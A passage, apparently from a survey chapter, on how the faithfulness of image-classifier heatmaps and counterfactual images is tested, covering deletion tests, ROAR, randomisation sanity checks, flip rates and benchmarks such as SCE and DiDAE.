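The tester has to fill each deleted region with something, which usually produces an image unlike any in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval region restored onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant grey, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. On an X-ray, though, the classifier might mistake a grey patch over clear lung for opacity.

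Such damage can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grey square over the shoulder disrupts the X-ray classifier enough to lower its probability to 0.10, and a second square over the opacity lowers it to 0.02. The area for the map that puts the shoulder first then drops from 0.52 to 0.20, which moves that map from the worst of the three to the best.

Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs. They replaced a random 90% of each image with its average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and most of the original fall came from testing the first network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

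Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Their classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines them through attention. When they painted patches black, with values far below any in the scans, confidence fell sharply whichever patches they chose. Deleting patches in random order gave an area of 0.355, and every heatmap method scored between 0.346 and 0.358. They also made the network skip the patches in its attention step, so that nothing had to fill the gap. Random order then scored 0.512, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336, and the other methods scored about 0.41. The top method also changed with the fill, but those differences were within the margin of error. The classifier was right only 57% of the time on three classes, so the order of the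 methods may not hold for a better one. Skipping patches is also impossible in convolutional networks, which Grad-CAM was designed for, because every filter needs a number in every position.

Even with a perfect fill, a deletion curve depends on the classifier's initial confidence. If that confidence is low, the curve stays low and the area under it is small, regardless of the map. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only detections that started with similar confidence.

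### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the damage that removing pixels does to an image. The tester computes a map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network can therefore learn that the filled areas carry no information. A map is judged better the further the new network's accuracy falls below the original's.

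"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports tests on 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were all worse than random selection at choosing which pixels to remove. They also did no better than a filter that marks the edges in an image without using the network. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both add noise to the image several times and compute a map for each noisy copy. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

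A weakness of ROAR is that it measures a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the X-ray classifier relies on the hospital mark and a map correctly highlights it. When ROAR erases the mark from every image, the new network learns to use the haze instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the map scores poorly even though it is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is removed, and they recommend testing at several levels of removal to find the point where it does.

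Song, Cha and Seo found a second problem with ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026). They blurred the maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a later variant of the test, it improved the result in 78 of 81.

Neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, so removing scattered pixels loses less information than removing a solid block. On photographs of birds, a retrained network still reached 71% accuracy after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% after losing a single random rectangle of the same area. Both sets of pixels were chosen without using the network. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that remove solid blocks. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues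 observed that both tend to remove whole objects while the other methods remove scattered pixels.

### Randomising the network

A less demanding test is whether the map depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases.

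Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backprop hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. Both looked much like the output of an edge detector. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when computed with the signs, but stayed high without them. The outline probably remained because the formula includes the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, which makes the input image visible in the map. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness could mistake the random network for the trained one.

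Guided Backprop does not fail the check on every task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the results. If a photograph shows a single object, any reasonable map will highlight it, so maps of different networks can look alike. The 2021 experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. For example, one network had to name a shape and another a digit in the same picture. On these images, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient. The paper concludes that the check gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop or the reverse, although it agrees that a map independent of the network is useless for debugging. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map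 can respond to every change in the network's weights and still highlight the wrong region.

### Why the tests disagree

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests into a single score by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It computes this score with two different fills because the result depends on the fill.

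Shanklin and colleagues proved that such conflicts can occur without noise or damaged images. In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three maps that offer different explanations of the score, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use each map's two highest-ranked features.

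| Map | Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each criterion, so any two criteria rank at least one pair of maps in opposite orders. Map 1 does better than Map 2 on infidelity, for example, but worse on sufficiency. The conflict comes from interactions between features. Feature 1 adds 12 points to the model's score when the other three features are present, but features 1 and 2 on their own score only 1. The model is otherwise ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

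Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. Infidelity samples perturbations and averages the squared error of each prediction. Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison and takes the drop in score. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of features and correlates the drops in score with each group's summed attribution. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in this form. ROAR doesn't fit because it changes the model as well as the input.

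On their account, the criteria disagree because they test different readings of a map. People can read its numbers as predicted changes in the score, as a ranking of features, or as a selection of features that are enough for the decision. Requiring the map to be accurate doesn't settle which reading to test, so testers have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons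 names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. The notice is therefore suitable for dividing up responsibility for the score, but poor for helping applicants find an error worth correcting. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this conflict. The choice is easier for a developer looking for shortcuts, because she wants to know what happens when only the mark is removed.

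### Checking the heatmaps of an AI-image detector

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues applied these lessons in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026) to a detector they built for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. People can use these fake photographs to claim refunds, and a moderator who rejects a claim might want to present a heatmap as evidence. The researchers therefore tested whether the heatmaps show what the detector uses.

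They first had to keep the detector from using file format as a shortcut. The real photographs and the generated images had different formats, and an early detector reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out data, largely by telling the formats apart. Its score fell to 0.7254 when they converted the generated images to the format of the real ones. They then trained the final detector on images that had all gone through the same last compression step.

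One test measured the average fall in a detector's score as image regions were blurred in the order of importance given by each heatmap. The same was done with a random map, and a method counted as successful only if the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the random map was entirely above zero. The test covered 200 real photographs with local AI edits and 60 fully generated images. It included fifteen attribution methods and two maps made without using the detector, one a blob in the centre of the image and the other an edge map.

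Of these seventeen maps, twelve beat the random map on the edited photographs and eight on the generated images. The centre and edge maps did not beat it on either set. Occlusion and RISE did best, with advantages of 0.176 and 0.177 on the edited photographs. Occlusion blurs one patch at a time and records the fall in the score. RISE, which comes from the paper that introduced the deletion test, averages the scores of many randomly masked copies. No variant of Grad-CAM beat the random map on either set, and one variant did significantly worse on the generated images. Grad-CAM was among the two best methods in the breast MRI study, so a good result on one classifier is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

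The outcome changed even between versions of the same detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on those photographs no map beat the random one, because the score barely changed whichever region was removed. The final detector flagged 75 of the 200 edited photographs, which gave the maps more detections to explain.

The researchers also knew which region each editing tool was supposed to change, so they could compare how well a map matched that region with how it did on the blurring test. The blob in the centre was nearly the best match for the edited regions, because people tend to edit the middle of a picture, but it failed the blurring test. One of the researchers' own methods passed the blurring test on both sets but matched the edited regions less well than the random map, so a moderator would probably have trusted the less faithful blob instead.

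Kuturin and colleagues don't regard the maps that pass their test as proven faithful. The test fills regions by blurring, which favours occlusion because occlusion also works by blurring. When they filled regions with the average colour instead, on the earlier detector, one family of methods went from a disadvantage to an advantage, but neither result was statistically significant, and they did not repeat the comparison on the final detector. In a separate run on 184 images, they measured infidelity, where lower scores are better. Integrated Gradients, which had passed the blurring test on both sets, scored 3.31, while maps that ignore the detector scored about 1.1 to 1.2.

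## How is the faithfulness of a counterfactual image tested?

A counterfactual image is supposed to change the classifier's decision, which is easy to check by running the classifier on it. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual images that change the decision.

Mertes and colleagues used the flip rate to show that translating images from one class to another does not by itself explain a classifier. Their pneumonia classifier was right on 91.7% of the test X-rays. They put every test image through an ordinary CycleGAN, which had learned to turn one set of X-rays into the other without using the classifier, and only 37.75% of the decisions changed. They then added a term to the generators' training objective. For a healthy X-ray $x$ and its translation $G(x)$, the term is

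$$\big\|C(G(x))-(0,1)\big\|^2,$$

where $C$ returns the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia". A translation that the classifier still considers 70% likely to be healthy costs $0.7^2+0.7^2=0.98$, and one that it considers 10% likely to be healthy costs 0.02. With this term, the flip rate rose to 94.68%. Adding disease was easier than removing it: 99.77% of the normal X-rays flipped, against 87.19% of those with opacity.

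The lower total is more informative. CycleGAN had learned how the two sets of X-rays differ, but most of its translations left the classifier's decision unchanged, so they could not have explained it. The higher total is less surprising, because Mertes and colleagues had trained the generators to change this classifier's output. It shows that the extra term worked, but not how the generators changed the output. They may have cleared the haze, added a faint pattern that happens to move the score, or cleared the haze and also altered something the classifier ignores.

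In principle, a tester can find such ignored changes by undoing the edit one piece at a time. Suppose a generator clears the haze from the invented X-ray, erases the hospital mark and brightens a shoulder, which lowers the score from 3 to −4. Restoring only the shoulder leaves the score at −4, so brightening it had no effect. Restoring only the mark gives −2 and restoring only the haze gives −1, so either change would have been enough to make the score negative without the other. But a generator usually alters every pixel a little, and someone has to decide how to divide the edit into pieces.

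### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Searching for a counterfactual and searching for an adversarial example can be the same computation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent. They say the difference lies in what the changes mean to people, and conclude that explaining deep networks well will require ways to interpret the networks' hidden layers. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds coincide, and derive upper bounds on how much their results can differ.

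Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proposes two formal differences between the two. An adversarial example is a misclassified image, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. They also differ in how much it matters that the edited image stays close to the original.

The true label doesn't separate useful edits from useless ones, however. If someone erases the hospital mark from an X-ray, the patient still has pneumonia, but the classifier no longer detects it. The edited X-ray is misclassified, just like one covered in invisible speckle, but it is useful because it shows developers that the classifier relies on the mark. Researchers who repair classifiers call such an image a false counterfactual because it changes only a spurious feature, although it can be entirely faithful to the classifier.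 They call an image a true counterfactual if the edit changes the feature that defines the class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows one of each for a classifier of smiles.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows that flipping the classifier's label is weak evidence that a counterfactual image is faithful. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. The network labelled all three images 7 with high confidence, so they pass the flip test equally. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, made by REVISE, a method that searches within a generator, looked much more like a 7. Altmeyer and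 colleagues don't assume that the third is the most faithful, because it depends on the generator as well as on the classifier.

Their alternative is to compare a counterfactual with what the classifier itself has learned about the target class. They start from random pixels and repeatedly change them in the direction that raises the target class's score, with a little noise at each step. The resulting images $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_n$ are samples of what the classifier takes that class to look like, and the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual $x'$ is its average distance from them:

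$$\mathrm{unfaith}(x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{dist}(x',\hat{x}_i)$$

This measure needs no generator, and it can favour an ugly image if the classifier has learned an ugly picture of the class. But it measures how typical an image is, not whether the edit isolates a cause. The sampling draws images with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the score of the target class. If $s$ for "no pneumonia" is the pneumonia score with its sign reversed, the X-ray without the mark has $s=1$ and the X-ray with neither haze nor mark has $s=4$, which makes the second about 20 times as probable ($e^3$). Most samples would resemble the second, so the measure would rate the edit that exposes the shortcut by removing only the mark as less faithful than one that removes both.

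In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) use a simpler test for adversarial flips. They blur each counterfactual slightly and run the classifier again, because blurring should destroy imperceptible patterns but leave visible changes intact. On handwritten digits, three methods produced images that were classified as the target class 100% of the time before blurring. After blurring, the rate was 61% for ExpGAN, a GAN-based method, 79% for C3LT, and 99% for their own method, Mirror-CFE.

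Chowdhury and colleagues' results also show that the blur test misses some adversarial images. On microscope images of blood cells, the success rates of PGD, a standard attack, and of Mirror-CFE's smallest edits both stayed at 99% after blurring, although they describe the blood-cell example they display for Mirror-CFE as adversarial. A coarse pattern can survive a blur and still mean nothing to a person. A large drop in success after blurring is therefore good evidence that a flip is fragile, but a small drop is weak evidence that it is meaningful.

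### Realistic images can be unfaithful

Papers on counterfactuals commonly report how realistic the images are, usually with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. But an image that hardly changes looks as real as the original and explains nothing, so a good FID is not enough. In the digit experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, REVISE had the best FID, 1.96 against 8.95 for C3LT, but the classifier assigned only 2% of REVISE's images to the target class, compared with all of C3LT's.

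Human judges can assess realism in place of a score. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work with retinal images sets of two real retinal photographs and one counterfactual. Participants had up to 20 seconds to pick out the counterfactual in each set. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. When the counterfactuals came from an older method without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists found 90.4% of them.

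In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, in 20 real and 20 counterfactual photographs. Their diagnoses matched the intended class for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals, not a significant difference. The researchers had chosen counterfactuals that more than five participants had already mistaken for real.

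Both tests show that the edits look like disease or health to a doctor, but not that the classifier relies on what the doctor sees. The diffusion model had learned from 2,631 additional photographs, most of them of diseased eyes, that the classifiers were never given. When only the ordinary classifier steered the diffusion model, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable, but it removed lesions even with this weak guidance. Clear lesions appeared in healthy eyes once the researchers added the gradients of a second, less accurate classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. How convincing the edits look therefore depends a good deal on the diffusion model and the second classifier, and the edits could include features that the ordinary classifier doesn't use.

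An unrealistic image may be more faithful to the classifier than a realistic one. Ilanchezian and colleagues also edited cross-sectional scans of the retina, and ophthalmologists picked out 66.7% of the images edited to look healthy. The edits had often filled the cavities left by disease with normal-looking tissue without restoring the retina's normal thickness. The diffusion model may have been unable to restore it, but the researchers also suggest that the classifier may have learned to use texture and ignore thickness. In that case, an image with the wrong thickness accurately reflects the classifier, and correcting the thickness would hide the classifier's flaw from the doctor.

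### The smallest change and the clearest one

The smallest change that flips a decision is often hard to see. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a face that the classifier places almost midway between "smiling" and "serious". A faint adjustment of unrelated pixels can change the decision, but a viewer would learn more from a clear change to the mouth alone. They therefore prefer an edit that changes few meaningful features to one that stays close to the original image.

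When Chowdhury and colleagues penalised the distance between the original image and the counterfactual during training, their generator learned to add invisible noise. Their final method moves the image's internal representation straight across the decision boundary and can stop anywhere up to the same distance on the other side. Clothing counterfactuals that stopped just past the boundary were mostly adversarial. The changes became visible closer to the full distance, but the average pixel difference on the digit images grew from 0.16 to 0.26.

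*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) compared computed counterfactuals with corrections that people made to misclassified images in two user studies. The participants made larger, meaningful edits rather than the smallest possible ones, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the other class. This is evidence about what people find natural, but an edit towards a typical member can easily include features that the classifier never uses.

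Ilanchezian and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the penalty for moving away from the original photograph. With a strong penalty (0.7), 27% of the diseased eyes kept their diagnosis after an edit meant to make them healthy. At 0.5 the share was 14%, and at 0.3 it was 6%. At 0.2 the edits removed the lesions in all but the most extreme cases, but they also heavily altered the blood vessels. The researchers chose 0.5 by visual inspection. Edits meant to add disease worked under a stronger penalty, and even at 0.7 only 4.1% of the healthy eyes were still diagnosed as healthy. No single penalty therefore gives the smallest sufficient change in both directions.

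### Checking the flips on a copy of the classifier

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues propose a set of measures that replace realism and distance. They start by separating flips that depend on one network's quirks from flips that reflect what it has learned. They train a copy of the classifier by distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, and give it different random starting weights. An adversarial pattern tuned to the original weights should fail on the copy, while a change to a feature that both networks use should succeed. The non-adversarial rate (NA) is the share of flips that carry over:

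$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

The dominant rate (DR) concerns which feature the counterfactual changes. It requires a dataset with two known, competing features, such as a face's smile and a mark in the corner:

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature prevails over the other in the classifier's decisions, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If $R_{\text{true}}$ is 90% and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is 45%, the dominant rate is 45/90, or 50%.

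For the other two measures, a separate network describes each image by a list of meaningful attributes, 40 of them in the case of faces. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the lists for the original and the counterfactual. Then

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)},\qquad \text{diversity}=1-\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2),$$

where the average leaves out the largest entry, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ belong to two counterfactuals of the same image. If an edit changes hair colour by 0.8, apparent sex by 0.3 and make-up by 0.1, the average of the last two is 0.2 and the sparsity is 0.75. If one counterfactual changes only the hair and another only the make-up, the cosine is 0 and the diversity is 1. Two counterfactuals that change the same attributes in the same proportions have a diversity of 0.

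Bender, Herrmann and colleagues used these measures to compare their Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) with three other diffusion-based methods: DiME, its faster variant FastDiME, and ACE, which passes the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model to filter out adversarial directions. In the most informative experiment, the classifier had to recognise smiles in photographs to which the researchers had added a corner copyright tag that correlated with smiling. All figures are percentages.

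| Method | Flip rate | Flips that carry over (NA) | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 |

DiME and SCE have similar flip rates, but only 12.4% of DiME's flips also flipped the copy. That is 11% of its attempts, compared with 94% for SCE. On the same task without the tag, 91.0% of DiME's flips also flipped the copy. A method that does well on an ordinary classifier can therefore fail on one with a shortcut, which is where developers most need it to work.

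The dominant rate shows another kind of failure on Square, a set of artificial images each showing a small square on a plain background. The classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of the square but had learned to rely on the background, which covers far more pixels. DiME flipped 31.9% of the decisions and had a dominant rate of 0, so its successful edits did not show the background as the main cause. SCE flipped every decision and scored 103.9%, which means that its counterfactuals changed the background slightly more often than the classifier's behaviour warranted.

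### How SCE searches

SCE builds on the idea that a classifier's score can have tiny ripples unrelated to its overall trend. For example, the score $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x)$ has a ripple that never shifts it by more than 0.1, but its slope is $1+10\cos(100x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. A search that follows the slope downhill will often move in the wrong direction and stop in the nearest dip. The slope averaged over a full ripple is 1, which matches the overall trend.

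Averaging an image classifier's gradient over many nearby images would take too long, so SCE trains a smoother copy of the classifier. The copy learns to match the classifier on ordinary images, mixtures of images and adversarial examples, and its neurons respond more gradually than the classifier's. SCE follows the copy's gradient, passed through a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. After each step it resets some regions to their original pixels, so that only a few parts differ. It stops when the original classifier's score crosses the chosen threshold. To find a second counterfactual for the same image, SCE blocks the direction of the first, so if the first removed a person's bow tie, the second has to change something else.

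The researchers then removed these mechanisms one at a time and repeated the test on Square.

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | NA | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| no diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 |
| no smooth copy | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 |
| no sparsity mechanism | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 |
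| no blocking of earlier directions | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 |

Without the smooth copy, the search almost never reached the boundary. Its perfect sparsity score is based only on the 2% of attempts that succeeded, so none of these columns means much without the flip rate. Without the sparsity mechanism, every decision still flipped and nearly all the flips carried over, but the dominant rate fell to 25.8%, so a robust flip can still present the wrong feature as the cause. Square has only four underlying factors (the two brightness levels and the square's position), so the ablation provides little evidence of how much each mechanism contributes on photographs.

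### Does the test favour SCE?

SCE follows the gradients of a distilled copy of the classifier until the original classifier changes its decision, so its images already reflect two networks, while DiME's reflect only the original. The non-adversarial rate then checks the result on another distilled copy. Even if both methods found equally meaningless patterns, SCE's would probably carry over to that copy more often.

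The published results limit how much this can explain. Without the diffusion model, SCE still searched on its smooth copy, but only 41.4% of its flips carried over. When the classifier on the tagged faces was a vision transformer, SCE's rate was 63.9%, not far above ACE's 54.6%. On the untagged smiles, ACE did better than SCE, 98.0% against 92.6%. A distilled copy therefore doesn't guarantee a good score. The dominant rate doesn't use a copy, and by that measure SCE leads by a wide margin on Square but trails FastDiME on the tagged faces. The ablation can't show how much the copy matters, because the version without it produced too few flips to judge. A fairer comparison would run DiME's search on the same smooth copy.

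The test can also reject a faithful counterfactual. Suppose the haze and the hospital mark always occur together in the images used for distillation. A copy that uses only the haze can then reproduce the classifier's outputs on all of them. Erasing the mark flips the original classifier but not the copy, so the flip counts as adversarial even though it exposes a real shortcut. A flip that fails to carry over to the copy is therefore weak evidence against a counterfactual unless the distillation data include some X-rays with only one of the two features.

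### DiDAE and the edits these measures miss

In October 2026, Bender, Kunz and colleagues, an overlapping team, used these measures again to evaluate DiDAE, which edits an image along one direction of a foundation model's representation at a time. The directions can come from labelled attributes, a statistical decomposition of the representation, or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the representation into many rarely active components. DiDAE moves each component as far as real images allow.

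A linear copy $P(z)=w^{\top}z+b$ of the classifier predicts whether such a move will be enough. Moving by $\delta$ along the direction $v_k$ changes the copy's score by $\delta\,w^{\top}v_k$, so the boundary lies at

$$\delta^{*}_k=-\frac{P(z)}{w^{\top}v_k}.$$

If the score is 3 and each unit of the "mark" component adds 2, that component has to fall by 1.5 to flip the copy's decision. If it can fall by only 1 in real images, removing the mark won't flip the decision.

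DiDAE checks its ranking of the directions a classifier uses by turning the promising edits into pictures and running the real classifier on them. It counts a flip as verified only if the decision changes and the intended component, as measured by the foundation model, moves the right way. Verified flips can be far fewer than predicted ones. The researchers trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using images selected so that a water jet would identify the fireboats. A linear copy of the classifier predicted 444 flips along the water-jet direction, but only 109 changed the real decision and 92 passed both checks. Another direction, which an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips and only 4 verified ones.

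These checks confirm that the intended component changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. On everyday photographs from ImageNet, many of DiDAE's edits changed the whole scene. Edits along a "tracks" direction, meant to explain how a classifier tells freight cars from passenger cars, often produced a view down the rails with no car in it.

The new benchmark repeats the comparison on three datasets whose training images contained a shortcut. It reports the share of all images with a flip that also carries over, here called the transferable flip rate. It also replaces the dominant rate $r$ with "unbiasedness", the smaller of $r$ and $1/r$, so that changing the dominant feature too often lowers the score as much as changing it too rarely. The faces below come from a blond-hair classifier that had learned to use a person's apparent sex, and the tissue images come from a tumour classifier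 that had learned to recognise the hospital.

| Dataset | Method | Transferable flip rate | NA | Unbiasedness | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | SCE | 92.1 | 93.4 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 73.3 |
| Square | DiDAE | 81.9 | 84.3 | 96.5 | 75.5 | 66.1 |
| Faces | SCE | 96.5 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Faces | DiDAE | 58.9 | 82.7 | 72.3 | 61.1 | 71.8 |
| Tissue | SCE | 43.0 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
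| Tissue | DiDAE | 58.3 | 61.7 | 56.8 | 31.5 | 7.9 |

On faces, SCE is much better at flipping decisions and DiDAE at changing one attribute at a time. These goals conflict when a classifier uses hair colour and apparent sex about equally. If DiDAE changes only the hair, the person's apparent sex still counts towards the original class, and the decision flips only about half the time. A failed flip shows that hair colour alone doesn't determine the decision, but every measure based on flips counts it as a failure.

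Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. SCE's diversity score on blond hair was 75.5% in 2025 and 22.8% in 2026, but between the two tests the researchers retrained the classifier on more heavily skewed data and replaced the list of 40 attributes with two, blondness and maleness. SCE's figures for faces and tissue in the 2026 benchmark also come from a single run, because each run takes days of computing.

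Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out that an adversarial pattern passes the non-adversarial test if it fools every network trained on the same data, and can score well on every other measure if it also fools the network that describes the attributes. They therefore drew sixteen faces at random and published every attempt by every method. In these images, many of SCE's flips came from masks and textures painted over the face, which its high scores didn't reflect. The 2025 paper had presented similar images more favourably, describing heavy make-up over the mouth and a black outline around the face as two different ways to reduce a smile for the smile classifier. Both descriptions could be right, because the classifier may really respond to black outlines, but a viewer can't easily tell such a response from an adversarial pattern.

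The random sample is a useful check, but the researchers who judged it also built DiDAE. They acknowledge that DiDAE also has an advantage on faces in sparsity, diversity and unbiasedness, because the network that measures the attributes was trained on the same labels as DiDAE's directions. They found no independent network reliable enough to replace it, and they propose a blinded study in which people judge unfiltered counterfactuals from every method. Until then, they give most weight to how well the counterfactuals help repair a classifier, because a meaningless edit should not help.

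### Counterfactuals without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues use no generator. They object that a generator explains one black box with another, so nobody can tell whether a change comes from the classifier or from what the generator has learned about normal images. Their method starts with an image that the classifier labels healthy, such as a brain scan, and finds the most similar image that it labels diseased. For the diseased image, a tool called ReX has already found a smallest set of pixels that keeps the diagnosis when everything else is masked. In the stricter version, masking only those pixels must also remove the diagnosis.

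The method then places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the evidence in the diseased one. It shifts the pixels under the rectangle step by step towards the values in the evidence and runs the classifier after each step. If no shift changes the decision, it tries a larger rectangle. A clinician can also choose the position to test whether altering one particular structure is enough to change the decision. The procedure uses no randomness, and each edit can be traced to a known image.

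Kelly and colleagues count a counterfactual $x'$ as successful only if it changes the decision and stays within a distance $t$ of the original:

$$\text{success}(x,x',t)=1\ \text{ if }\ C(x)\neq C(x')\ \text{ and }\ d(x,x')<t,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $C$ returns the classifier's decision. The researchers tested 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They limited how far each image could change using LPIPS, which uses a trained network to measure how different two images look. The stricter version succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at a limit of 0.25 and on 67% of the skin images at a limit of 0.48. *GANterfactual*, retrained on the brain scans, flipped most of the decisions, but none of its images stayed within even the loosest limit on pixel-by-pixel distance. Its outputs also resembled one another much more than real scans do, which suggests that it had learned one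 standard transformation and applied it to every patient. The flip rate that Mertes and colleagues reported for X-rays could not have revealed this. On the skin images, *GANterfactual* and a diffusion method succeeded more often than the new method once the limit allowed large changes.

The distance limit favours a method designed to make small local edits. Bender, Kunz and colleagues decline to report distances because many tiny changes spread over an image score well but are useless to the user. The new method restricts its edits to one region, which makes them easier to find, but the sharp edges or unnatural brightness of a rectangle of transplanted pixel values may flip the decision. An optional smoothing step reduces such artefacts. ReX also has to fill the masked pixels with some value, usually zero, so the choice of fill affects this evidence, a problem it shares with deletion tests.

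Kelly and colleagues accept that their edits need not look like disease. If a small, medically meaningless patch makes the classifier predict a tumour, they count that as a finding about the classifier. This is reasonable for an audit, since the edit did change the classifier's decision and the auditor can see where the image was edited. But their evaluation measures only whether the decision changes and how close the image stays to the original, and an adversarial example can score well on both. Running the edited scans through a retrained copy of the classifier would show whether the patches reveal something the classifier learned from the data or a quirk of one set of weights.

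## Can one test rank the two for faithfulness?

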